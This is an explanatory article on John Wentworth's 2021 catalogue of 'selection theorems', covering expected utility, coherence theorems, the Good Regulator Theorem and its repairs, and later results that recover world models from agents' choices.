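# "Some Existing Selection Theorems": John Wentworth's 2021 catalogue of results about the structure of agents

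## What a selection theorem is, and what the post lists

An agent, in economics and AI research, is a system that takes in information and chooses actions that favour some outcomes over others. Bacteria, people, trading firms and game-playing programs can all be agents. Nearly all agents exist because some process kept them and discarded their rivals. Natural selection discards organisms that leave few descendants, machine-learning training discards versions of a network that score badly, and competition discards firms that lose money. On 30 September 2021, John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), posted a short annotated list of mathematical results to the Alignment Forum. He interpreted each result as a statement about what kind of agent such a selection process will produce.

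Wentworth's list is the second of three posts. *Selection Theorems* (2021), posted two days before it, defines his terms and invites collaborators. *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), posted on 1 October, describes theorems he hoped somebody would prove. He wrote all three for people who might prove such theorems, so the list has no proofs and gives most entries a few paragraphs and some links.

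### Expected utility, Bayes' rule and dominated strategies

Nearly every entry relies on the idea of maximizing expected utility. Suppose someone must decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella. A utility function gives every outcome a number, say 7 for rain with an umbrella, 0 for rain without one, 6 for sun with an umbrella and 10 for sun without one. If the chance of rain is 30%, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.3, and leaving it at home has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so an expected utility maximizer leaves it at home.

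We can add a barometer that falls before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Bayes' rule updates the old probability of rain to a new one, the posterior, using how often the barometer falls before each kind of day. After a fall, the probability of rain is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. Carrying the umbrella is now worth about 6.6, and leaving it about 3.7.

A strategy is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. For example, someone who buys a barometer reading every morning and never acts on it has a dominated strategy, because they could skip the purchase, do everything else the same, and save money whatever the weather.

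### Type signatures

Programmers use "type signature" for a description of what a function takes in and gives back. Adding one and doubling are different functions with the same signature, a number in and a number out. Wentworth stretched the term to cover a whole agent, whose type signature answers three questions:

- **Representation:** what are the agent's high-level parts, and what mathematical objects describe them?
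- **Interfaces:** what passes between those parts, and between the agent and its environment?
- **Embedding:** how does this abstract description relate to the physical system that carries it out, the cells or circuits?

When an agent is modelled as an expected utility maximizer, its representation is a utility function and a probability distribution. Its interfaces are observations, which update the distribution, and actions. The embedding is usually only behavioural equivalence, which means that the real system, whatever goes on inside it, responds to every input as the idealized one would.

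*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), by adamk, illustrates the idea with two imaginary mopping robots. One prefers a polished floor when the floor is bare and a bare floor when it is polished, so it applies and strips polish forever. The other polishes the floor and moves on. adamk attributed the first robot's problem to a goal that takes the room's current state as input. Wentworth corrected this in the comments, saying that both goals may well take the room's state as input but that they differ in their output. The working robot's goal assigns each state a number, which the robot acts to increase. The stuck robot's goal may output only an action or a preferred next state. Preferred next states can form a cycle, which is impossible when each step must increase the number.

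Charlie Steiner commented under the first post that a modeller can pick whichever description is convenient, treating human beliefs as propositions on one occasion and as probabilities on another. Wentworth replied that the system "is not necessarily going to play along". If a predictive model's distribution has two separate peaks, for example, its single best estimate is misleading. This is a fair reply. It shows that some descriptions fit badly, but leaves open whether only one fits well.

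A selection theorem is a theorem that implies something about which agent type signatures a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The definition is deliberately loose, so a theorem can qualify without mentioning selection, and may just describe what the best designs have in common. It may also settle only one aspect of an agent. The catalogue's argument about subagents, for example, concerns how many utility functions an agent has and does not cover world models or internal architecture. Wentworth readily accepted a candidate from Linda Linsefors, who had proved results with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell about how certain learning algorithms behave when the payoff depends on both their choice and the probabilities with which they choose. One theorem he wanted would explain why organisms that stay in one place seldom develop brains.

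### From "dominated" to "selected"

Several of the catalogued results establish only that strategies of the wrong type are dominated. That is a fact about a comparison between strategies, and it takes further premises to get from there to a prediction about what will exist. Wentworth supplied them in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. For every strategy without the type signature, some other strategy dominates it.
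2. The space of available strategies is rich enough to contain the dominating ones.
3. The selection process can find them.
4. The theorem's assumptions fit the process, so that what counts as doing better in the theorem is what the process rewards.

Therefore the process will produce, at least approximately, a strategy with the type signature.

The theorem itself supplies the first premise, except that the dominating strategy may also lack the type signature and be dominated in turn. If there are infinitely many strategies, with guaranteed scores of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each one dominates the one before it and there is no best one. A theorem needs an extra condition to rule this out.

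Richness matters because selection compares only the strategies that are present. In the umbrella example, suppose one person is convinced that it always rains and always carries the umbrella. No strategy dominates this one, since nothing else does as well on a rainy day, and it averages 6.3. Another person follows the barometer correctly but also pays 0.1 each morning for a second reading and ignores it. This strategy is dominated, yet it averages 8.02. If only these two compete, the dominated strategy survives and the undominated one is eliminated. The waste disappears only when a third competitor follows the barometer without paying the fee. An undominated strategy therefore avoids a certain kind of waste, but it can still be badly wrong about the world.

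Most applications have trouble with the fourth premise. Under a coherence theorem, an agent that avoids dominated strategies behaves as if it maximized expected utility. These theorems typically measure performance in something like money, which the agent can spend, save and exchange. The measure in natural selection is the number of descendants, and as adamk pointed out, reproductive fitness is a useful label for living things, not a physical quantity that an organism could store. Wentworth thought that the coherence theorems apply most easily to financial markets and that other cases need careful thought about what corresponds to a bet.

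### Broad and robust optima

Wentworth's third post is mostly about the remaining premise, that selection can find the better design. Natural selection works through small mutations, so if everything close to a design is unfit, no chain of small improvements leads to it, however fit the design itself is. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, has the same limitation because it adjusts the parameters a little at a time. Theorems about the best possible design can therefore describe something that no real process reaches.

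Wentworth's remedy was to look for theorems about optima that are *broad*, meaning that small changes to the design reduce performance only slightly, and *robust*, meaning that the same holds for small lasting changes to the environment. Real selection processes test designs in only a finite sample of environments, so he expected noise in the sample to make robust designs more likely.

Selecting for robustness is one way to get agents that make their own choices. A decision fixed during selection has to work in every environment the agent will meet, so it can help to leave the decision to the agent, which can use what it observes. In the umbrella example, the best fixed rule averages 7, while following the barometer averages 8.12. Wentworth took the general argument from *Risks From Learned Optimization*, a paper on trained systems that carry out searches, and thought a full formal version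 would be a promising project.

Breadth was supposed to give a route to *modularity*, the division of a system into parts that interact little with each other. The informal case is reasonable. If many parameters affect only the inside of one part, and that part has a narrow connection to the rest, then many changes leave the overall performance alone. Wentworth also offered a calculation, and here the argument goes wrong. For a score *f* that depends on two parameters, he measured the width of a peak by the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives,

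*f*₁₁ *f*₂₂ − *f*₁₂²,

where *f*₁₂ is the interaction between the parameters. The determinant shrinks as the interaction grows, and he concluded that peaks are broadest when interactions are small. But a smaller determinant means a *broader* peak, at least if breadth is the area of parameter space in which the score stays close to its maximum. That area is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. With *f*₁₁ = *f*₂₂ = −1, raising the interaction from 0 to 0.8 cuts the determinant from 1 to 0.36 and makes the area about 1.7 times as large. His conclusion does hold if breadth means the loss in the worst direction, since the steepest curvature rises from 1 to 1.8. So whether broad optima favour modular designs depends on which kind of breadth a given process responds to, and that is still to be worked out.

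Simulations provide some evidence that modular systems evolve in environments whose goals vary in a modular way. In May 2022, in the episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Wentworth said that the field still lacked the right language for modularity. He expected theorems based on the wrong concept to assume too much and prove too little. He also called "selection theorems" a bad name.

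### The six entries

The catalogue's entries differ a good deal in how much of an agent they describe.

| Entry | What it assumes | What it concludes about the agent | Behaviour or internal structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gooder Regulator Theorem | A fixed causal diagram of the agent's parts; pressure for good outcomes and for a small internal model; outcomes that depend flexibly enough on later information | The best model is equivalent to the posterior over states of the system | Internal structure, though the diagram already assumes the parts |
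| Coherence theorems | Well-defined bets and, usually, a money-like resource | An undominated agent acts as an expected utility maximizer | Behaviour |
| Kelly criterion | A sequence of independent bets, with stakes up to the agent's whole wealth | Agents that maximize expected log wealth at each step have the highest long-run growth rate, with probability 1 | Behaviour |
| Subagents | The coherence setting, plus internal state on which nobody can bet | An undominated agent acts as a committee of utility functions; with probabilities included, this is a conjecture | Behaviour |
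| Power-seeking theorems | Conditions on the structure of the environment | Optimal strategies for most goals involve similar, power-seeking actions | Behaviour |
| Description length minimization as utility maximization | A fixed encoding of outcomes | Maximizing expected utility is interchangeable with minimizing expected description length | Neither; no agent need be present |

Wentworth did not count the power-seeking theorems as selection theorems, but he hoped they might provide a substitute for money in environments that have none.

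The last column matters because the programme aims to learn about the structure of agents. Jesse Clifton and a coauthor observe, in an Effective Altruism Forum post on norms of rationality, that arguments from dominated strategies concern whether one can model an agent's behaviour *as if* it followed a norm. An agent's behaviour can fit such a model whatever its internal structure.

Adam Shimi's analysis of Wentworth's posts, dated 18 October 2021 on LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* tag page, made the same point. Shimi held that all the existing theorems constrain only behaviour, even the Gooder Regulator Theorem, which he treated as a result about what information an agent must be able to retain. On his account, a selection theorem has three ingredients: a selection pressure, a class of environments and a constraint on the agent. The pressure may be a *mechanism*, such as natural selection,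 or a *criterion*, such as never accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Existing proofs mostly use criteria, and anyone who applies them must explain what enforces the criterion in the real world. A class of environments with a wide variety of situations makes the theorem easier to prove, because more situations can expose a flaw, but harder to apply, because the real setting must contain that variety.

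Shimi argued that theorems about internal structure could at best be probabilistic, because any selection mechanism will sometimes find an ad hoc design that works. Such theorems would have to show that most working designs have the structure, or that designs with it are easier to find. Researchers can test such claims by sampling agents from a selection process and counting how many have the predicted structure, or by looking for a large population of successful agents without it. Wentworth welcomed this as a way to bring ordinary empirical work into the subject. Shimi left open how to tell whether a theorem's conclusion still means what it seems to mean when it is applied to a real system.

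### What Wentworth hoped to gain, and what followed

Wentworth claimed in the first post that good enough selection theorems would go most of the way towards solving the hardest parts of alignment. Rohin Shah, who was preparing a summary for his Alignment Newsletter, asked how. He could imagine a theorem showing that alignment happens by default, but if there is a problem to solve, he did not see how such theorems would quickly lead to solutions.

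Wentworth's answer covered human values, which he ranked as more important, and trained systems that may contain agents nobody intended to build. Shah's earlier writing on inferring people's values had concluded that the task requires more assumptions. Wentworth thought a theory of what evolution selects for could supply them, starting with what kind of thing a human value is. (He doubted that it is a utility function.) For trained systems, a theorem could indicate which training pressures produce unintended agents and what to look for inside the network.

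Shah replied that he now understood Wentworth's position much better, and he added both uses to his summary. His opinion of the programme hardly changed, since he had thought it worthwhile from the start. He still preferred to study particular paths by which advanced AI might develop, and he repeated that coherence arguments need an added assumption, such as a resource the agent does not value for its own sake. But he thought the work would be more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed. Both of the uses Wentworth hoped for depend on knowing what is inside an agent, and only one entry in the table tries to show that.

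The first post received favorable reviews on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's parent site. Vika called the agenda one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment. DragonGod compared it to the proof that sorting *n* items by pairwise comparison takes time at least proportional to *n* log *n* in the worst case, on any hardware. But DragonGod also thought the word "agent" was too narrow, because a language model trained only to predict text is powerful but not obviously an agent. DragonGod proposed theorems about whatever an optimization process produces.

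Thomas Kwa was more reserved. His comment most likely dates from the winter of 2023–24, because it mentions LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, whose review phase RobertM announced in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) on 22 December 2023. Kwa valued the idea that any argument from coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection, but he had not seen much research on selection theorems in the years since and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at the time. The posts that LessWrong has since gathered under the tag partly support his impression. They include a 2022 project on modularity and a 2025 attempt to rule out agents that are mere lookup tables, but several of the later entries explain theorems that originated elsewhere, including a result that robust agents learn causal models of the world. The term has stayed in use, and Aran Nayebi adopted it in 2026.

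## World models: the Good Regulator Theorem and its repairs

The first entry in Wentworth's catalogue, the Gooder Regulator Theorem, is his repair of an older result from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby argued that controlling a complex system requires modeling it. They applied this to the brain too, arguing that if it regulates successfully and efficiently, it must learn by forming models of its environment.

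### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem has three variables: the state of a system *S*, the action of a regulator *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends only on *S* and *R*. For a heating controller, *S* could be the weather, *R* the heater setting and *Z* the room temperature. The regulator receives *S* and responds to it, possibly at random.

Conant and Ashby called regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures in bits how widely the outcome is spread:

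H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby preferred it to measures such as average error because it also works for outcomes that people can only sort into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

The main step of the proof shows that an optimal regulator never randomizes between actions with different outcomes. Suppose cold, mild and hot weather are equally likely. The controller brings the room to 20 degrees in mild and hot weather, but in cold weather it picks with equal probability between a setting that gives 20 degrees and one that gives 15. The room is then at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 15 with probability 1/6, so the temperature has an entropy of 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so the controller should always use the 20-degree setting in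 cold weather, which reduces the entropy to zero.

An optimal regulator may still randomize between two settings that both give 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby considered this unnecessarily complex and excluded it. The remaining regulators take one fixed action in each state, so *R* is a deterministic function of *S*, which is what they meant by a model.

### Why this is not yet a model

The regulator in this proof receives the state directly, so it doesn't have to infer the state, or even use it. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather when the heater is off, a controller that always leaves the heater off achieves zero entropy. "Always off" is a deterministic function of the weather, so it qualifies as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* (2025) and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence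 of a model.

A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. Alex Turner, who proved the catalogue's power-seeking theorems, imagined streets that tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only some of the time, so the outcome varies. A regulator that does nothing counts as better, because the streets are reliably full of garbage. "Good" in Conant and Ashby's title therefore has little to do with its usual sense, though this is not an error in the proof, since they stated their definition openly.

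Wentworth thought entropy was an acceptable choice because one can turn a problem about utility into one about entropy by making worse outcomes more random. For example, an outcome with utility −2 could come with two coin flips. A reader correctly replied that the conversion needs a correction term. With the coin flips added, a guaranteed utility of −2 has an entropy of 2 bits. An even chance of −1 or −2 is better on average but has an entropy of 2.5 bits, because the uncertainty about which utility occurs adds 1 bit to the average of 1.5 flips. Wentworth's own repair avoids this problem by using expected utility from the start.

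### Wentworth's repair

In the first stage of the repair, the regulator observes *S* only indirectly, through data *X*. The expected utility of each action depends on *X* only through the posterior, P(*S* | *X*). If two values of *X* give the same posterior, the same action is best for both, and a regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly will take it both times. Such a regulator acts as if it calculated the posterior and discarded *X*, but it need not actually do so.

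Wentworth was unsure whether the same holds for entropy. The best response to one input depends on the responses to the others, because two inputs can each lead to a perfectly predictable outcome and still give high overall entropy if those outcomes differ. Alfred Harwood showed in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does hold for entropy. If the whole policy is fixed except for the probability of taking action *a* rather than *b* after one particular input, the distribution of outcomes is a mixture of two fixed distributions. A mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the lower-entropy one, so randomizing never helps. Responding differently to two inputs with the same posterior amounts to randomizing on a single combined input, so that never helps either.

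Harwood's version also allows chance to affect the outcome. Harwood stressed that it describes only inputs and outputs. A commenter objected that the theorem does not cover an ordinary thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature without modelling anything. Harwood agreed that the setup is a toy model but defended it as a way to study optimization.

The second stage, which became known as the Gooder Regulator Theorem, adds a memory and a delay:

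1. Data *X* arrive, which are evidence about the state *S*.
2. The regulator stores a summary *M* of the data and loses the rest.
3. A later input *Y* determines the task, meaning how the outcome will depend on the action and the state.
4. The regulator chooses an action *R* using only *M* and *Y*.

The regulator must act optimally on every task, and *M* must contain as little information as that allows. *Y* carries no information about *S*. If *U*(*r*, *s*, *y*) is the expected utility of action *r* in state *s* on task *y*, then the value of *r* after data *x* is

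Σ P(*s* | *x*) *U*(*r*, *s*, *y*), summed over the states *s*.

The theorem shows that *M* takes the same value after two sets of data exactly when they give the same posterior. Each direction has a short proof.

**Equal posteriors give equal memories.** If *x* and *x*′ give the same posterior, the sum above is the same for both, for every action and task, so the same responses are best after both. Distinguishing *x* from *x*′ in memory would therefore improve no decision, and merging their two memory values would make the memory smaller. So the smallest adequate memory has *M*(*x*) = *M*(*x*′).

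An optimal regulator must store different values of *M* for data with different posteriors, provided the set of tasks is *sufficiently rich*. This means that for any two sets of data with different posteriors, the best actions differ on at least one task. Suppose *M*(*x*) = *M*(*x*′) although the posteriors differ. On a task where the best actions differ, the regulator has the same *M* and *Y* in both cases, so it responds the same way. That response is wrong in at least one case, so the regulator is not optimal.

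For simplicity, the proof assumes that the best response is always unique. If several responses tie for best, the requirement of a minimal memory determines which one to use.

### An example with two readings

Suppose a hidden coin shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The regulator reads it twice, and each reading is correct with probability 0.8. After two 1s, the posterior probability of 1 is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 16/17. After two 0s it is 1/17, and after one of each, in either order, it is 1/2.

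The regulator must then accept or decline one of two bets on 1, without knowing in advance which one it will be offered. The first bet wins 3 if the coin shows 1 and loses 1 otherwise, so it is worth taking when the probability of 1 is above 0.25. The second wins 1 or loses 3, so it is worth taking only when that probability is above 0.75.

| Readings | Chance of these readings | Posterior probability of 1 | First bet | Second bet | Memory state |
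|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.34 | 16/17 | Take | Take | A |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 0.32 | 1/2 | Take | Decline | B |
| 0, 0 | 0.34 | 1/17 | Decline | Decline | C |

The regulator needs three memory states. It can discard the order of the readings, which cuts the information it stores from 1.90 bits to 1.58. If it only faced an even-money bet, two states would be enough, because taking and declining the bet are equally good after mixed readings. Mixed readings could then share a state with either of the other two cases, and the regulator would need to store only 0.92 bits. So an even-money bet alone is not a sufficiently rich set of tasks.

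### Is the memory an "explicit Bayesian world model"?

Wentworth wrote in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* that under this theorem "the system's internal structure includes an explicit Bayesian world model". The example suggests that "explicit" is too strong. A, B and C are only labels. An engineer could connect the sensor to a three-position switch, and no part of the device would represent the number 16/17 or apply Bayes' rule. If each reading were correct with probability 0.9, the posteriors would be 81/82, 1/2 and 1/82, but the same switch with the same responses would still be optimal, so nobody could discover the posterior by examining *M*.

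A reader pointed out in reply to Wentworth that, in general, many different systems lead to the same optimal *M*, so only the regulator as a whole encodes the posterior. Someone who knew both *M* and the best response to every task could, up to technicalities, work out the posterior. With only the two bets in the example, they could tell just whether it was above 0.75, between 0.25 and 0.75, or below 0.25.

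The theorem also assumes that the agent has a separate memory through which all the evidence must pass. Under that assumption, it does establish which distinctions the memory preserves, which is a fact about the agent's internal structure, not just its behaviour.

The setup fits machine learning fairly naturally. *X* can be the training data, *M* the network's weights, and *Y* the new inputs the network must handle after training. Wentworth expected the theorem to apply to most architectures, provided someone identified the variables carefully in each case. But trained networks are not optimal, and ordinary training does not directly minimize the information in the weights. Later theorems assume neither optimality nor minimal information.

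### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which performs well under a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its training or architecture. Richens and colleagues then studied the case where the environment stays the same and the goals change.

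Their proof is a procedure for estimating probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose a button starts a machine with probability 0.3, which an experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can achieve by pressing the button 100 times and having the machine start either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is well below 30 and "at most *k*" when *k* is well above 30. The experimenter can estimate the probability by finding the value of *k* at which the choice changes and dividing it by 100.

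This works in environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can observe the whole state and get from any state to any other. Say the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for all goals with up to *n* successive sub-goals. The error in the estimate of a transition probability *p* is then at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

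For *p* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when *n* = 101 and 0.02 when *n* = 1,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results, even an optimal one, need not reveal anything useful about the size of any transition probability.

The paper also tests the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the method seems to work for agents that are good only on average.

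The model here is information that an outsider can extract from the agent's policy. The agent need not contain a separate part that stores it, and Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses it for planning. The agent also needs less causal knowledge here than in the 2024 theorem. An agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other, but it may need to know this if the environment itself changes.

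*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize and cannot observe everything, and requires them to be good at a smaller set of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) approaches the same question by measuring the information shared by a reward-maximizing agent and its environment.

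### Average performance is enough

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, needs only low *average* regret, where regret is the proportion by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. The proofs rest on a lemma about a single bet. Suppose an agent must bet for or against an event, and the better side wins with probability 1/2 + *m*, where *m* is the margin. If the agent takes the worse side with probability *w*, its chance of winning falls by 2*mw*. Dividing by the best possible chance gives

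regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

An agent with low regret can therefore rarely choose the wrong side when the margin is large. With a margin of 0.25, the factor multiplying *w* is 2/3, and it rises with the margin. If the average regret over all bets is 0.02, wrong choices on bets with at least that margin make up on average at most 0.02 / (2/3) = 0.03, or 3%, of all choices. If half of all bets have such a margin, the agent is wrong on those at most 6% of the time.

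Nayebi first applied the lemma to the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues. With a margin of 0.25 again and *n* attempts, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is at most about 1.73/√*n* plus 1.5 times the average regret, ignoring a term that shrinks like 1/*n*. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the bound is a little under 0.05. With a single attempt, it is greater than 1 and so useless. This limitation is inherent, because a bet on one attempt depends only on whether the probability is above one half.

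The next theorem concerns memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least *m*. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way in each case, so it will often be wrong after at least one. Its average regret over the two is at least 2*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

In the coin example, suppose the sensor goes blank before an even-money bet, and the regulator's memory no longer distinguishes two 1s from two 0s. Averaged over these two cases, it picks the winning side half the time. If it had remembered which pair it saw, it could have picked the winning side with probability 16/17. Its regret is 15/32, or about 0.47, which is the minimum the theorem allows.

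This theorem does not require minimal memory or perfect play, but it also forces the memory to preserve fewer distinctions than Wentworth's theorem does. The agent need not store the mixed readings separately, because they have no margin on an even-money bet. Nayebi proved that if memory is also assumed to be minimal, the memories of any two agents with vanishing regret on the same tasks must match up to relabelling. Nayebi also derived a kind of modularity, in which the memory must preserve the distinctions that each group of tasks needs if the tasks fall into separate groups. A single memory with no separate parts could do this, so the result is much weaker than the division into parts that Wentworth hoped to explain.

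Even-money bets do not reveal an agent's probabilities, even if the agent plays perfectly, because the best bet is the same whether an event has probability 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi showed that the probabilities are revealed when the agent repeatedly chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery, with a different known chance of winning the lottery each time. The fraction of choices in which the agent prefers the event is an estimate of the probability it assigns to the event. With ten lotteries, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent's choices in the coin example would give estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for posteriors of about 0.94, 0.5 and 0.06. For an optimal agent, ten lotteries give estimates that are never off by more than 0.05, and more lotteries make them more precise.

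### Models that an observer ascribes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers every successful regulator, including the thermostat, by changing what it means to have a model. In the paper, an agent regulates successfully if there is some set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur alongside that internal state within the set. If a thermostat's heater is on only when the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is in that range.

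Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that is still possible. It may also include others, as if the agent had forgotten something. The beliefs contain no probabilities, and they depend on the goal and set of situations the observer chose. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the agent has a separate memory, or whether anyone could reconstruct an unknown environment from its choices.

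Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop, which has only one internal state, as an example of a trivial case. An observer can ascribe to it the permanent belief that the environment is in an acceptable state, so the theorem holds but is uninformative. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each clue and affect where they look next. Virgo and colleagues expect most organisms and robots to fall between the two, but they do not yet have a way to measure where.

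## Utility functions: coherence theorems and subagents

The catalogue's second entry, coherence theorems, concerns both the utility function and the world model that an expected utility maximizer needs. Wentworth listed Dutch book theorems, the complete class theorem, Savage's theorem and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. None of them quite shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility, though Wentworth read them all that way.

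### What the theorems prove

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.60 for another worth 1 if it does not. It buys both for 1.20, collects 1, and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If it instead priced each ticket at 0.40 and was willing to sell at that price, it could sell both for 0.80 and have to pay out 1. Only prices that add up to 1 are safe. An agent is open to a sure loss exactly when its prices break the rules of probability. A companion theorem covers agents that don't update by Bayes' rule, and neither theorem restricts what the agent wants.

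The complete class theorem derives probabilities from known utilities. In the umbrella example, someone who carries the umbrella only when the barometer has *not* fallen averages a utility of 1.4 on rainy days and 6.8 on dry ones. Carrying it only when the barometer has fallen averages 5.6 and 9.2, so the first policy is dominated, and no probability of rain makes it the best. Always carrying the umbrella is undominated, and it is best for anyone who believes it rains on at least 70% of days. The theorem guarantees that every undominated policy is optimal for some set of probabilities.

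The fundamental theorem of asset pricing is a similar result for markets. If no combination of trades gives a riskless profit, there are probabilities under which every asset's price equals its expected payoff, ignoring interest. For example, if a share will be worth 90, 100 or 110 next month, an option (the right) to buy it then for 100 pays 10 if the share reaches 110 and nothing otherwise. If that option costs 2.50, the probability of 110 must be 0.25. An option to buy at 90 pays 10 if the share is at 100 and 20 if it is at 110. If this second option costs 10, the probability of 100 must be 0.5, which leaves 0.25 for 90. Wentworth gave this kind of calculation as a typical way to get probabilities from coherence conditions. These probabilities need not match anyone's beliefs, because prices also reflect how much traders want money in each outcome.

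Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which people often cite alongside these, concerns preferences among lotteries with known probabilities. An agent's preferences match the expected values of some utility function if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* as *Z*, then *X* is at least as good as *Z*.
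- **Independence:** if the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, it also prefers a chance of *X* to the same chance of *Y*, when it would otherwise get *Z* in both cases.
- **Continuity:** if *Y* ranks between *X* and *Z*, some mixtures of *X* and *Z* are better than *Y* and others are worse.

Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from an agent's preferences among actions. It requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including absurd ones such as a sunny picnic if it rains.

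The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do, but they cover only beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. So none of these theorems shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility. Defenders of the term "coherence theorem" use it more loosely, for any theorem on which avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour guarantees some kind of consistency. Several of the results fit this definition, but it does not close the gap Thornley identified.

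Philosophers try to close it with *money pumps*, sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off if it violates a condition. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If each taxi ride costs 10, this person is back in San Jose after three rides and 30 poorer, with the same preferences that would lead them to repeat the loop.

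### Four assumptions behind the bets

Wentworth warned that these theorems rely on assumptions that are easy to miss, such as that the agent can bet on whatever it cares about. A parent may want a child to be happy, not just seem happy, but no one could settle a bet on whether the child really is. A reader suggested treating such agents as if they chose among von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. Wentworth replied that the probabilities in those lotteries come from outside the theorem, so a modeller needs a separate reason to use them, and they may not be the agent's own. He wanted to know in what sense a gut bacterium approximates an expected utility maximizer and a rock does not. The claim about the bacterium becomes trivial if the modeller has enough freedom in choosing the model.

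The assumption of a money-like resource can also fail if the agent values the trades themselves. A tourist who enjoys being driven around the bay can pay 30 for the three taxi rides without losing anything.

Hidden internal state can make an agent's preferences look contradictory. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences look contradictory only to an observer who doesn't record where the traveller came from.

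Finally, an agent may have trouble predicting itself. Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to go running tomorrow or stay at home. They may pay 90 for a ticket that pays 100 if they stay at home, and then stay at home to collect. The price doesn't measure their original probability, because buying the ticket made them more likely to stay at home.

### Coherence does not imply goals

The tourist example is a mild case of a general problem that Rohin Shah raised. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function over complete histories of the world, such as one that assigns 1 to the histories in which the agent does what it actually does and 0 to the rest. Even a robot that twitches forever is a utility maximizer by this standard. Shah concluded that coherence alone does not imply goal-directed behaviour, though he thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI for other reasons.

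Grace (2021) disagreed with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Another critic replied that training rewards results, so it would eliminate any preference for going in circles. This is a good reason to expect agents that care about outcomes, but it relies on a fact about training that isn't part of the theorem.

Wentworth and David Lorell added such a premise explicitly in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, without uncertainty, and only the final state has value. Suppose it can reach every state from every other in one step, but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, the state where it stays must be at least as good as all the others. The same is true wherever it starts, so all states must be equally good. More generally, if an optimal policy sometimes chooses *X* over *Y* and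 sometimes *Y* over *X*, then *X* and *Y* must have equal value. The theorem identifies the policies for which these equalities link every final state, so that they are optimal only if all final states have equal value.

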